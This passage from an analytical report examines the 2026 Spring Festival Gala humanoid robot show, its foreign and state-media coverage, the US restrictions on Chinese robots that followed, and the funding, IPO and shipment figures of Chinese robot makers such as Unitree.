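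The next day, an H2-X failed to land a side flip during a kung fu demonstration at a conference in Hangzhou and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Bianews, a self-published technology account on the Chinese portal iFeng, wrote that the lower leg had come off at the joint. Unitree had not commented publicly by 25 October and did not reply to Global Times.

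The cause of the fall is unknown. The robot seems to have lost its balance before the leg broke, so both the control software and the structure may have been at fault. The H2-X is a new model that was not yet in mass production, and its fall is weak evidence about the reliability of the G1s at the gala. On Weibo, some users called such glitches a natural part of progress, while others wanted stronger materials and more testing.

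Still, the accident shows how little a launch video can prove. Unitree could choose which attempts to include in the video, but had only one attempt at each move in front of the audience. Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the launch demonstrations were autonomous, remotely controlled or pre-programmed, and that the advertised endurance of about eight hours refers to standing. A rescue robot has to work on rubble or wet ground, where falls are likely, and survive them without losing a leg.

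Wang Xingxing spoke at the same conference about the difficulty of moving from demonstrations to practical use. He said that embodied intelligence could have its "ChatGPT moment", a breakthrough in robots' ability to understand and carry out real-world tasks, as early as 2027.

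## How the message reached the rest of the world

CMG also offered the gala to foreign audiences. In a press release dated 16 February, the day of the show, CGTN reported working in 85 languages with more than 3,500 media outlets in over 200 countries and regions. CGTN did not explain what an outlet had to do to be counted, so a website that ran one clip may count as much as a station that showed all four hours. The figures show how widely CMG distributed the gala, but not how many foreigners watched it.

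CGTN also wrote that the robots had "amazed overseas netizens", but the press release is dated the same day as the show, which left little time to gauge reactions abroad.

CMG made the robots easy for foreign newsrooms to cover. CCTV+'s *China-Spring Festival/Humanoid Robots/Development* (2026) is a package of gala footage and interviews dubbed into English, for use outside mainland China. A station could use it to produce a report without sending anyone to Beijing. CaribVision's *Humanoid robots steal the show China 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026) has a Beijing dateline and describes the robots as "dazzling audiences", so the Caribbean broadcaster probably took the text from CMG or another Chinese source.

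Readers in Pakistan could find two different accounts of the gala. The state news agency ran the article in which Xinhua called it a "powerful statement". The Express Tribune, a private newspaper, ran Reuters' *China's humanoid robots take centre stage for Lunar New Year showtime* (2026), with a subheading about Beijing using prime-time television to promote its manufacturing drive.

The online audience is hard to measure. On 17 February, Al Jazeera's *Humanoid robots perform advanced martial arts at Chinese New Year gala* reported nearly half a million views on YouTube. That count came only a day after the show and left out other platforms, so the eventual total was surely higher. But CMG had counted 23.1 billion views on domestic media by the same morning.

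Clips also spread through individual accounts. Evrim Kanbur, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, shared the robots' kung fu on X and called it "mind blowing", according to *Chinese New Year Robot Kungfu Gala* in The Nightly, an Australian site. Kanbur wrote that humanoids had first appeared at the gala in 2025, but UBTech's humanoids had danced there years earlier. The Nightly described viewers in its headline as "both impressed and terrified".

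### What foreign journalists thought the message was

Al Jazeera wrote in a subheading that Beijing was sending "a message to the world". Ramesh Srinivasan, an AI policy specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the broadcaster that China was making a clear "statement" about its capabilities, aimed at its US rivals in particular.

This interpretation is reasonable because competition is among the main reasons for China's robot policy, but the gala's director, Yu Lei, had not mentioned rivalry with other countries in her interviews. A programme made for Chinese families on New Year's Eve would also be an odd way to address Washington, so the foreign message was probably a welcome extra.

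Srinivasan was more interested in what the technology would do to people. He asked how humanoids would affect the working class economically, and what would happen as more of them appeared on the battlefield. He also expected people to turn to robots and AI as therapists, companions and even partners, and asked, "Do we really want this?" The gala touched on two of these subjects, with robots swinging swords in one act and keeping a grandmother company in another, but presented both as entertainment.

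Reuters focused on industrial policy. Georg Stieler, who heads the robotics practice at a technology consultancy, told the agency that the gala differs from similar events elsewhere in "the directness of the pipeline from industrial policy to prime-time spectacle". He added that companies that appear on stage gain government orders, investor attention and market access.

Good evidence supports part of Stieler's argument. Embodied intelligence entered the Party's plans in October 2025 and featured in several of the gala's acts four months later. The link between policy and stage was less direct for the companies, however, because they reportedly had to pay to appear, and UBTech and AgiBot declined. Reuters compared the gala to the Super Bowl, which it resembles in its advertising as well as its audience.

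Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told Reuters that the government might favour humanoids over other robots because they combine China's strengths in AI, hardware supply and manufacturing in one story. Zhao also called them the most "legible" type of robot for the public and officials. An official who could not judge a new motor or an AI model can see that a robot has done a backflip. But a backflip may impress an official more than a dull machine that would be more useful in a factory.

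Reuters also reported that Xi Jinping had met five robotics start-up founders in the past year, compared with four entrepreneurs from electric vehicles and four from semiconductors. Both of those industries are much larger, which suggests that robotics gets unusual political attention for its size.

The Reuters story mistakenly calls Doubao, a chatbot featured in the opening sketch, an Alibaba product. Doubao belongs to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and a competitor of Alibaba in AI.

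Reuters was also too generous in taking the backward falls in the drunken boxing as a sign of "fault recovery", the ability to get up after falling. Those falls were part of the choreography.

Foreign outlets often relied on Chinese sources for the facts, even when they interpreted them independently. Al Jazeera credited CGTN for its list of world firsts, and Live Science got its list from Unitree. Neither reported checking the records independently, but Live Science added its own judgement, calling the moves "creepily impressive".

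More sceptical coverage followed. On 18 February, The Guardian's *China's dancing robots* (2026) noted that no robot had fallen and asked in its headline how worried people should be. The experts it consulted disagreed, with some pointing to the robots' limitations and saying people should view the display with state propaganda in mind.

### How state media used the foreign coverage

The day after the gala, CGTN reported on the foreign coverage under the heading "Global media hails China's robot showcase", citing the Associated Press, CBS, El Español, Reuters and the Independent. According to CGTN, the Associated Press described the humanoids as a recurring centrepiece of the gala and a sign of China's strength and ambition in AI-powered robotics, and CBS praised the robots' seamless movements.

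CGTN credited Reuters with finding advances in "multi-robot collaboration, AI decision-making and fault recovery". The Reuters story from the night of the gala mentions coordination and fault recovery, but not decision-making. The addition is significant because, of these abilities, decision-making is the one a choreographed routine demonstrates least.

CGTN then cited the Independent for the claims that the gala turned industrial strategy into prime-time entertainment and that China was betting on automation to offset an ageing population. Both claims appear in the Reuters story, the first as a remark by Stieler. The Independent had probably republished the Reuters story, in which case CGTN presented one article as two separate endorsements.

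CGTN also described an "immediate" payoff for manufacturers, citing the G1's arrival in Europe. But it reported in the same article that the robot was "already available in Spain". The robot was therefore on sale before the broadcast, so its arrival in Europe is not evidence of the broadcast's effect.

Two weeks later, Science and Technology Daily's *China Moves Ahead in Humanoid Robotics* (2026) collected more foreign comments. Reyk Knuhtsen, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, had told CNBC that people should take the robots seriously after the gala. Zornitsa Todorova, of Barclays, pointed to China's control of almost the whole supply chain, from rare earths to batteries. The article also quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the progress of Chinese technology companies "amazingly fast", though he was talking about Chinese technology in general and said that companies were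 "near the frontier" only in some areas.

The omissions are easiest to see where the original article is available for comparison.

| Foreign outlet | Quoted by | What Chinese readers of the foreign press would recognise | What the Chinese outlet left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Jazeera | Science and Technology Daily | China's rapid progress, and the potential of humanoids in industry and farming | The statement to US rivals, and the questions about workers and war |
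| Reuters | CGTN | The link with industrial policy, and the drunken boxing as a technical advance | Beijing's push to "dominate", and the rewards for companies on stage |
| The Guardian | Neither | Nothing | The robots' limitations, and the warning about propaganda |

CGTN could not have quoted The Guardian's article, which came out a day later, but Science and Technology Daily could have. Its reporters would also have seen Srinivasan's questions if they read the whole Al Jazeera article, which is short.

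State media was open about the government's role. CGTN called the gala "industrial policy in action", and Science and Technology Daily predicted that China would "continue to dominate" the sector. Both outlets kept the evidence of national strength but cut the doubts about whether the technology would be good for people. Science and Technology Daily then discussed China's proposals for global AI governance, presenting the country as responsible as well as advanced.

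Both articles were in English, so they were aimed largely at foreigners. CGTN called three of the companies Magic Atom, Galaxy General and Songyan Power, which are versions of their Chinese names. This made them harder for foreign readers to look up, because the companies sell abroad as MagicLab, Galbot and Noetix.

### Unitree on America's Got Talent

On 2 June 2026, Unitree's robots appeared in the season premiere of *America's Got Talent*, a competition on the US network NBC with a $1 million prize. Eight G1s danced with Wu Yufei, a dancer from Sichuan, according to Chow's (2026) South China Morning Post article, *US public cheers dancing Unitree robots while Congress looks to ban them*. The studio audience gave them a standing ovation. Simon Cowell, a judge known for harsh remarks, called the act "nuts, but brilliant", and all four judges voted to send it through.

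The show's previous season averaged close to 6 million viewers an episode. If the premiere drew a similar number, its audience was roughly twelve times the number of YouTube views that Al Jazeera reported for the gala. Many Americans may therefore have first seen a Unitree robot dance on NBC rather than in a clip of the gala.

The robots returned to America's Got Talent on 8 September with a martial arts routine set to "Lit", by the Chinese pop star Lay Zhang. Global Times' *Unitree robots dazzle America's Got Talent with martial arts* (2026) reported the performance, and People's Daily Online also carried the story, so the American show too became material for Chinese state media.

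The talent show was a more favourable setting for Unitree than the gala had been. American viewers saw the robots as contestants in a familiar programme and didn't have to think about China's Five-Year Plan. Analysts told Chow that the appearance could help Americans accept Chinese robots, and that the views of the public and lawmakers were diverging. The evidence for this divergence is thin, because studio audiences go to talent shows to cheer, and someone can enjoy a robot dance and still not want the robot in a police station.

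### Washington's restrictions

American lawmakers were already worried about Chinese robots before Wu BOT. In 2025 every member of the House Select Committee on China signed a letter calling Unitree a growing security threat. They wanted the government to put the company on three blacklists, including the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

On 26 March 2026, 38 days after the gala, the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, introduced the American Security Robotics Act. It would stop the federal government from buying or operating ground robots, including humanoids, made by foreign adversaries. The Robot Report describes a similar bill from senators Bill Cassidy and Chris Coons, which targets humanoids with built-in AI.

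*Cotton, Schumer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026) gives the main reasons for the bill. The sponsors say that Chinese robots contain backdoors that would let an outsider take data or control the machine. Schumer also accused China of trying to flood the American market.

The GUARD Act, which three members of the House introduced on 3 June, goes further. Security agencies would have a year to review humanoids and four-legged robots from China and other adversaries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment, would then add any that the agencies judged dangerous to its Covered List, which keeps products off the US market. Any robot the agencies failed to review in time would be added automatically. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to cooperate, but it could also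 ban a harmless robot because an agency did not review it.

The bill came out the day after Unitree's first appearance on NBC. The timing was probably a coincidence, since a bill with bipartisan sponsors and a page of endorsements takes more than a day to prepare. Its lead sponsor, John Moolenaar, chairs the House Select Committee on China. In the committee's *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots* (2026), he says that "generous state subsidies" let Unitree and others sell at artificially low prices, and that Chinese robot companies have close links to the military. CGTN had presented the same industrial policy as an achievement.

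Neither launch statement mentions the gala or gives an example of a hijacked robot. Some supporters stand to gain commercially. Peggy Johnson, head of the American humanoid maker Agility Robotics, welcomed the GUARD Act as an "important market signal" for US companies. Ghosh (2026), in *The Dominance of Chinese Humanoid Robotics and a Rare Bi-Partisan Congressional Bill*, argues that the Senate bill is probably also meant to protect American industries that have fallen behind, and that this kind of political language can hurt Asian Americans. The security risk is still real, because a networked robot carries cameras and microphones into private rooms, and someone who takes control of it can also move it.

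The House put part of its effort into the annual defence bill. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that Section 163 would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to adversaries, but would not restrict commercial sales. *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) adds that the Pentagon would have to begin assessing whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide.

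The House passed the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The vote is a poor measure of opinion on robots because members were voting on the whole military programme and the House had arranged to attach an unrelated election bill.

The FCC acted before Congress finished, adding foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List on 28 July. A group of security agencies convened by the White House had judged that the devices posed an unacceptable risk. They include humanoids and four-legged robots, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). New models cannot get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States unless the Pentagon approves an exception.

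The statuses below come from WTFVote's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026), ModernAction's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026), PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026), Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), and the FCC.

| Measure | Whom it restricts | Latest reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
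| American Security Robotics Act | Federal agencies | In committee since March (Senate) and April (House) | WTFVote, ModernAction |
| GUARD Act | Sellers of robots from adversary countries | In a House committee in September | PolicyRisk |
| Defence bill, Section 163 | The Pentagon | Through the House, but only through committee in the Senate by mid-October | Cooper and Burke |
| FCC Covered List | Sellers of new foreign-made models | In force since 28 July | FCC |

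The FCC rule does not replace the bills. It does not affect purchases by federal agencies, which the Cotton-Schumer bill covers. In the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar on the FCC's Move to Block New Chinese Robots* (2026), Moolenaar says he still wants Congress to pass the GUARD Act so that a future administration cannot easily reverse the policy.

Formally, the rule applies to every foreign country. *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, says the rule is widely understood to target China. China's commerce ministry called it discriminatory and threatened countermeasures. Reuters' sources expected many suppliers from countries other than China to get exemptions (Ma, 2026, *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*).

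The two Unitree models that performed at the gala, the G1 and H2, remain legal to sell because the FCC had already authorised them, so the robots could return to NBC six weeks after the rule took effect. Unitree's next models are at risk, and the H2-X it unveiled in October would presumably need an exception. Unitree has also warned investors that the FCC could extend the restrictions to existing products.

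The United States provided 13.3 per cent of Unitree's revenue in the latest period covered by its prospectus, down from 19.54 per cent in the previous period. Losing that market would hurt, but Unitree could lose more if other countries copied the rule, because overseas customers as a whole provide more than 40 per cent of its revenue.

### An Australian wake-up call

Marina Yue Zhang, who studies relations with China at the University of Technology Sydney, used the gala to argue for a change in Australian policy. Zhang (2026) called the show a "prime-time industrial signal". In her view, Australia was still debating chatbots while China turned robotics into an industry.

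She identified three gaps in Australian policy. The country needs safety standards that settle who is responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm. It needs rules for screening suppliers before robots enter hospitals, ports or care homes. It also depends heavily on imported parts, which makes its own robots slow and expensive to build.

Zhang recommends that Australia focus on specialised robots for mining, farming and care, where it has expertise or too few workers, rather than copy China's humanoids. This advice is sensible, though most of it would have applied before the gala too. The broadcast gave her a reason to make the argument to a general audience in February.

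Her approach leaves more room for trade than Washington's. An Australian hospital could buy a Chinese robot that passed the screening, while an American buyer of a new model has to wait for the Department of War to make an exception. Zhang wants Australia to stop debating whether AI will replace jobs and start choosing its industries, which would leave Srinivasan's question about workers unanswered.

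### Admiration and alarm

No published survey appears to have asked people outside China about the country, or its robots, before and after the gala. Without one, nobody can say how much soft power (influence through attraction) the show produced. The applause on NBC and the comments under viral clips can't settle the question, because they come from people who chose to watch.

The robots' skill also inspires both admiration and alarm. "Impressed and terrified" describes a single reaction to a robot that can do a backflip with a sword, and a better performance would probably increase both feelings. The NBC dance was less threatening than the gala fights, but eight weeks later American security agencies judged foreign robots an unacceptable risk.

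The gala probably did not cause that decision. Congress has been concerned about Unitree since at least 2025, and the official reasons are about data, remote control and supply chains. The show may have made it easier to interest journalists and voters in the subject, though there is no direct evidence of this in the public record. It did not address the security concerns, since people cannot learn from a dance where a robot sends its camera footage. Independent inspections of the software would help more.

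If Srinivasan is right that Beijing wanted to impress its American rivals, then the alarm in Congress over Chinese robots is partly a success for Beijing. But it is a setback for Unitree, which wants to sell robots to Americans.

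## What the companies gained afterwards

Before the gala, the companies were betting that exposure would bring them funding and policy support, according to Sixth Tone. The consultant Georg Stieler told Reuters that companies on the gala stage gain government orders, investor attention and market access, but he gave no figures. His claim about investors has the most support since February, as three of the four companies raised large sums within six months. There is much less evidence of government orders, and Unitree's access to the American market has worsened.

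### Two funding rounds in two weeks

On 2 March, 14 days after the broadcast, Galbot announced 2.5 billion yuan in new funding and Noetix announced about 1 billion. Galbot's investors included the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund and the state-owned oil company Sinopec. Chendao Capital, which is linked to the battery maker CATL, led Noetix's round. Lv presented both deals as a financial benefit of appearing on the show.

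The gala can't be the whole explanation. Chinese stock markets reopened after the holiday on 24 February, only four trading days before the announcements. A state fund is very unlikely to examine a company, agree a price and commit money that quickly, so the talks must have begun before the show. But investors had known since late January that both companies would appear, and may have taken the publicity into account.

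Galbot had closed its previous funding round only in December and had reorganised its shareholdings in late 2025 to bring in new investors more easily, according to Gasgoo's *How a Show in Spring Festival Gala Become a "Critical Leap"*.

Noetix had also raised money in the autumn. *Just after the Spring Festival Gala* (Wei, 2026) reported that the March announcement brought the total for the latest round to nearly 1 billion yuan. That wording suggests the money came in instalments, some of which investors may have agreed to before the broadcast. Noetix also became a joint-stock company in February, according to Huanqiu. Chinese companies usually take this step before a stock market listing.

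### Unitree goes public

On 20 March, 32 days after the gala, the Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted Unitree's application to list on its STAR Market. Unitree wanted to raise 4.2 billion yuan, and its last private funding round, in June 2025, had valued it at 12.7 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Unitree Robotics Files for $608 Million STAR Market IPO* (2026). The exchange scheduled its review for 1 June, according to Global Times' *Shanghai Stock Exchange to review Unitree Robotics IPO on June 1* (2026). The securities regulator approved the registration on 2 July.

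Investment banks expected Unitree to be valued at more than 40 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). The final IPO price of 150.80 yuan a share valued the company at about 61 billion yuan, based on 404.46 million shares including the new ones. That was almost five times its value in June 2025.

The offer announcement, printed in 中国证券报 (2026), the China Securities Journal, warned investors that the price was high. The price was 219 times Unitree's 2025 profit, compared with an average of 39 times for its industry category. Excluding one-off items, which had reduced the profit, Unitree's multiple was 103.

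Small investors still applied for more than 8,000 times the shares set aside for them, according to Open Magazine's *Unitree's $904-Million Robot Bet* (2026). Applicants paid nothing unless they received shares, so this figure overstates how much money they had ready to invest.

Unitree's shares began trading on 19 August at 1,100 yuan, 629 per cent above the issue price (Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut*, 2026). At that price, the company was worth 444.9 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026). By early afternoon, Sina Finance was reporting a price above 900 yuan.

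Unitree's shares then lost more than half their opening value. 东方财富网's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (2026) reported a low of 404.03 yuan on 15 October and a recovery to 809 yuan on 10 November. 卢's *持续拉升，宇树科技涨超10%，市值超2600亿元* (2026) reported that they were trading at 651.89 yuan on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 | Share price (yuan) | Value of Unitree (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August, issue price | 150.80 | 61.0 |
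| 19 August, opening price | 1,100 | 444.9 |
| 19 August, later in the day | 900 | 364.0 |
| 15 October, low | 404.03 | 163.4 |
| 10 November, high | 809 | 327.2 |
| 23 November | 651.89 | 263.7 |

Unitree received only the issue price. It sold a tenth of the company for 6.1 billion yuan, 1.9 billion more than it had planned to raise. At 900 yuan a share, the same stake would have brought in about 36 billion. The first-day jump in the share price instead enriched earlier shareholders and those lucky enough to get new shares.

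Unitree plans to spend about 2 billion yuan of the money on AI models for its robots, the part of the technology that Wu BOT tested least.

The later price movements had little to do with the February broadcast. The shares rose by more than 60 per cent in the seven trading days to 26 October, according to the same news site, even though the H2-X lost part of its leg in public during that period. In November, investors learned that Apple researchers had tested a control system called HALO on Unitree's G1. Across 360 trials in six previously unmapped places, the robot's average success rate was 91 per cent (胡, 2026, in *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元*).

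### The state's share of the offering

Unitree reserved a fifth of the new shares for strategic investors, who receive a guaranteed allocation and must hold their shares for a fixed period. Five of these investors have links to the state, according to the list in 中国证券报.

| Investor | Connection | Amount (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| National Social Security Fund | State pension reserve | 140.8 |
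| Kunlun Capital | China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC) | 136.2 |
| Southern Power Grid's investment arm | State-owned electricity company | 136.2 |
| Tianyi Capital | China Telecom | 136.2 |
| CITIC Securities Investment | The offering's underwriter | 122.0 |

Together they bought about 671 million yuan of shares, or 11 per cent of the offering and 1.1 per cent of the company. CITIC's purchase is poor evidence of official enthusiasm because STAR Market rules require the underwriter's subsidiary to buy a set share of the offering, though the other four investors had more choice.

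Private companies invested similar amounts. The AI company DeepSeek bought 140.8 million yuan of shares, and a company linked to Tencent invested 136.2 million. DeepSeek agreed to hold its shares for three years, while the pension fund and the three state-owned companies' investors agreed to hold theirs for one.

State money clearly did flow to companies that had appeared at the gala, but MIIT had been calling for such investment since 2023.

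### What happened to MagicLab

MagicLab has the least to show for its appearance. On 23 January, the day MagicLab announced its gala partnership, co-founder Gu Shitao said the company was speeding up its plans to list and that there could be developments as early as 2026 (Gasgoo's *MagicLab Major News*, 2026). The company evidently used the gala to prepare for investors.

In August the company still had its gala title on the front of its brochure for the World Robot Conference. The brochure, 魔法原子 (2026), lists a first funding round of 150 million yuan in December 2024 and a second of several hundred million in May 2025, both before the gala.

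MagicLab showed three new robots to European buyers at the IFA electronics fair in Berlin in September. The company's vice president, Wei Bing, said in 紫牛新闻's November article *寻“新”记企业调研行①|“95后”工程师揭秘机器人研发* (2026) that customers in public safety and inspection were placing repeat orders. The article does not mention a listing or new funding. MagicLab may have raised money privately, and its close ties to Dreame, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners, could make it less dependent on outside investors. But if appearing at the gala reliably led to investment, MagicLab would probably have announced some by now, as the other three companies did.

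### Sales and rentals after the show

Within two hours of the gala's start, searches for robots on JD.com had risen by more than 300 per cent, customer enquiries by 460 per cent and orders by 150 per cent, according to CGTN. Orders came from more than 100 cities. In JD.com's sale later that night, models from MagicLab, Unitree and Noetix sold out within minutes, 郑 reported.

The timing is good evidence that the show caused the rush, though the discounts that night helped. The size of the rush is unknown because CGTN did not give the number of robots sold. A 150 per cent increase could mean going from 20 orders to 50, and a model can sell out in minutes if the shop has only ten. Enquiries rose three times as fast as orders, so many viewers were probably curious about a robot without wanting to buy one.

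According to Particle News, an automated news-summary site, Galbot reported hundreds of orders within 24 hours for its G1, a wheeled robot unrelated to Unitree's G1. At the JD.com price of about 700,000 yuan, 200 orders would be worth 140 million yuan, more than the reported cost of a gala act. This would be the best commercial result of the four companies, but it is Galbot's own claim, and it is unclear from the summary whether the company counted signed contracts with deposits or only expressions of interest.

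Rentals also rose. The rental platform Botshare told Cheng that it had received more than 1,000 orders for the holiday, and that orders were up nearly 70 per cent from a comparable earlier period. It expected the total to pass 5,000, but that forecast was about five times the number of orders it had reported. New Year is also a busy season for shopping centres and company parties, which would have hired some of these robots without the gala.

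### Government orders and market access

Neither the shopping figures nor the rentals show whether the government bought more robots. The proper test would compare the public tenders that Unitree won in the months before and after the 2025 and 2026 galas, and do the same for a rival that did not take part. Stieler did not offer such a comparison, so the claim about government orders remains unproven.

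Unitree's share offering shows how state investment could lead to state orders. In the offer announcement, Unitree said it preferred strategic investors that could help its business, and that investors who were also customers or potential customers should give its products priority in trials and purchases when other conditions were equal. Oil companies and power grids have many sites to inspect, and Li Qiang had encouraged state-owned companies to open such workplaces to new technology.

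By 9 November, Kunlun Capital, one of these investors, and a related CNPC manufacturing company had agreed to set up a joint venture with Unitree and a Beijing technology company, according to 胡. The venture plans to supply robots for industrial work. This is the clearest case of a state-owned group becoming Unitree's business partner after the gala, but CNPC's interest probably came more from what robots could do at its sites than from the martial arts performance nine months earlier.

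Access to the US market has become more restricted. The FCC has blocked new foreign models, and the Pentagon has put Unitree on its list of Chinese military companies, as lawmakers had demanded in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). MagicLab's trip to Berlin is weak evidence of better access in Europe, since companies can exhibit at a trade fair without having appeared on television.

### Did the gala cause the investment?

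Poe Zhao, the Beijing analyst, told Reuters that "in an early market, attention becomes a resource". This view has some merit, because investors have to choose between more than 100 companies with similar robots, and CMG's background checks and a clean live performance give them some information about four of those companies. Gasgoo also described a gala partnership as a strong endorsement that makes it easier to attract investors.

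But the companies that could pass those checks and afford the fee were likely to attract investors anyway. Unitree was already profitable and preparing to list. Galbot was already valued at $3 billion, and CMG's own fund had invested in Galbot and Noetix before the show.

It is just as hard to tell whether an earlier gala appearance helped Unitree raise money. Sina Finance noted that Unitree appeared at the gala in 2021 and completed three funding rounds in 2022. But the company also launched the Go1, a consumer robot dog, in 2021, and investors could have been impressed by the gala, the robot or the founder.

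Companies that did not appear in the 2026 gala also raised a lot of money. Lv's article about the benefits of the gala mentions LimX Dynamics, which raised $200 million, and GalaXea and AI² Robotics, which raised 1 billion yuan each. Together they raised about 3.4 billion yuan, almost the same as the 3.5 billion that Galbot and Noetix announced.

In July, LimX raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2.21 billion (Dina, 2026, *LimX Dynamics hits a $2.2bn humanoid valuation*). EngineAI, which had held a robot combat league instead of going to the gala, filed for a Hong Kong listing in June after investors valued it at $1.5 billion (Dina, 2026, *Humanoid robot maker EngineAI files for a Hong Kong IPO*).

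This comparison is slightly biased against the gala because it uses successful companies from a much larger group. Most of China's humanoid makers did not raise a billion yuan in early 2026, while two of the four on stage did. Still, the comparison shows that investors were willing to back a strong company that had not appeared.

AgiBot is the most useful comparison, since it was as well known as the gala companies but chose not to take part. Reuters reported on the night of the gala that both AgiBot and Unitree were preparing to list in 2026. In August, Fortune reported that AgiBot was still planning to list in Hong Kong. AgiBot had also gained another route into the stock market by buying a controlling stake in Swancor, a listed materials maker. Swancor was worth more than 85 billion yuan on 9 November, according to 东方财富网's *宇树科技，市值重回3000亿元* (2026).

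Swancor's value is not a direct measure of AgiBot's, because Swancor has its own business and AgiBot owns only part of it. But AgiBot evidently still had access to the capital markets after missing the gala. Unitree did list first, though its profits and earlier start explain that better than Wu BOT does. AgiBot is also an imperfect comparison, because it had other sources of attention, having shown its robots to Xi Jinping and staged its own gala.

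Some companies benefited from the gala without paying anything. None of the four performers had listed shares in February, so viewers who wanted to invest in robots had to invest elsewhere. On 20 February, shares in UBTech rose by as much as 13 per cent in Hong Kong and those of Dobot, another robot maker, by 23 per cent, according to Particle News (2026). On the mainland, robot shares jumped when trading resumed on 24 February but then fell below their starting level, Cheng reported.

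The gala probably helped the performing companies somewhat by making them better known to investors who were already looking for robot makers. If Unitree paid a fee of 100 million yuan, the gala had to raise its issue price by only about 1.7 per cent for the company to recover the money from its share sale. Nobody could detect an effect of that size in a share price that doubled within a month. Noetix's funding round was much smaller, so to recover the same fee, it would have needed investors to pay about 11 per cent more for their stake than they would have without the gala.

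## What China's humanoid industry makes and who buys it

Unitree put 25 humanoids on stage for Wu BOT, 24 G1s and one H2. Based on figures in its prospectus, the company shipped that many in less than two days on average in 2025. Chinese companies now build far more humanoids than their foreign rivals. But most buyers want the robots for research, teaching or performances, and only a small share go to factories and warehouses.

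### Why nobody agrees on the number

Omdia, a London research firm whose count for 2025 is the most widely quoted, put world humanoid shipments at about 13,000, including 5,168 from AgiBot, 4,200 from Unitree and 1,000 from UBTech (TechNode, 2026). Those three Chinese companies account for 80 per cent of the total. Estimates of China's total share range from about 85 per cent, from the bank Barclays (cited in Fortune, 2026), to 95 per cent, from the research firm IDC (2026).

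Unitree's own figures are higher than Omdia's. In 2025 the company made 5,716 humanoids, shipped 5,511 and sold 5,215. Customers had not yet accepted the other 296 shipped robots, so Unitree could not book the revenue from them. AgiBot was the world's largest maker by Omdia's January figures, but Unitree claims first place based on its own shipment count. Omdia published on 8 January, before companies had closed their annual accounts, so it must have estimated part of the total. By June, Fortune was citing Omdia for more than 5,000 robots from each company, which suggests that Omdia had raised its figure for Unitree.

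The count also depends on the definition of a humanoid. Unitree counts only what it calls "pure" humanoids, which excludes two-armed robots on wheels. A firm that includes wheeled machines will get a higher total and rank Galbot, for example, much higher.

Counts of humanoid shipments for the first half of 2026 differ even more. GDN Online reported the lowest count, from the Californian firm Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research (2026) published its own count, and Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reported IDC's. The two highest counts come from Chinese industry bodies and appear in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and in Tao and Zhang (2026), *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

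| Who counted | Robots shipped, January to June 2026 | What the total covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | World | GDN Online |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | World | Counterpoint Research |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | World | Gasgoo |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers | ChinaTechNews |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 | China | Tao and Zhang |

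The three research firms' growth rates imply similar shipments for the first half of 2025, between 4,700 and 5,500 humanoids. Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint also rank the same five companies in the same order for 2026 and give Unitree the same 31 per cent share, according to a Forbes article quoted by Counterpoint Research.

The committee's figure of 40,000 is hard to reconcile with Counterpoint's estimate that the five largest makers shipped about 19,000 robots between them. If both figures are right, the rest of China's 150 or so humanoid companies would have had to ship another 21,000, or nearly 150 each, and most of them are start-ups. The committee may be counting types of robot that the research firms leave out. As an industry body, it also has more reason than they do to prefer a broad definition.

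Estimates of China's share vary for a different reason. Smart Analytics Global attributes 97 per cent of shipments to Chinese makers, as does the committee, although the committee's total is twice as large. IDC gives China 77.9 per cent but seems to count robots shipped to customers in China, wherever their makers are based.

### Forecasts that the year overtook

Morgan Stanley expected humanoid sales in China to more than double in 2026, to around 28,000, according to Fortune's June article. IDC's count for the Chinese market is the most comparable figure, because most others include exports. It had passed 19,000 by the end of June, two thirds of the full-year forecast. Unless sales fell sharply after the summer, the forecast was too low.

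The research firms now expect higher shipments. Counterpoint projects over 50,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2026, and Smart Analytics Global projects around 60,000. For 2030, Smart Analytics Global expects half a million and IDC expects 510,000.

China now has the batch production and the globally influential companies that MIIT called for in 2023. AgiBot and Unitree together ship about three quarters of the world's humanoids, according to Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint. Whether humanoids become as disruptive as the ministry predicted depends on how people use them.

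### Who buys from Unitree

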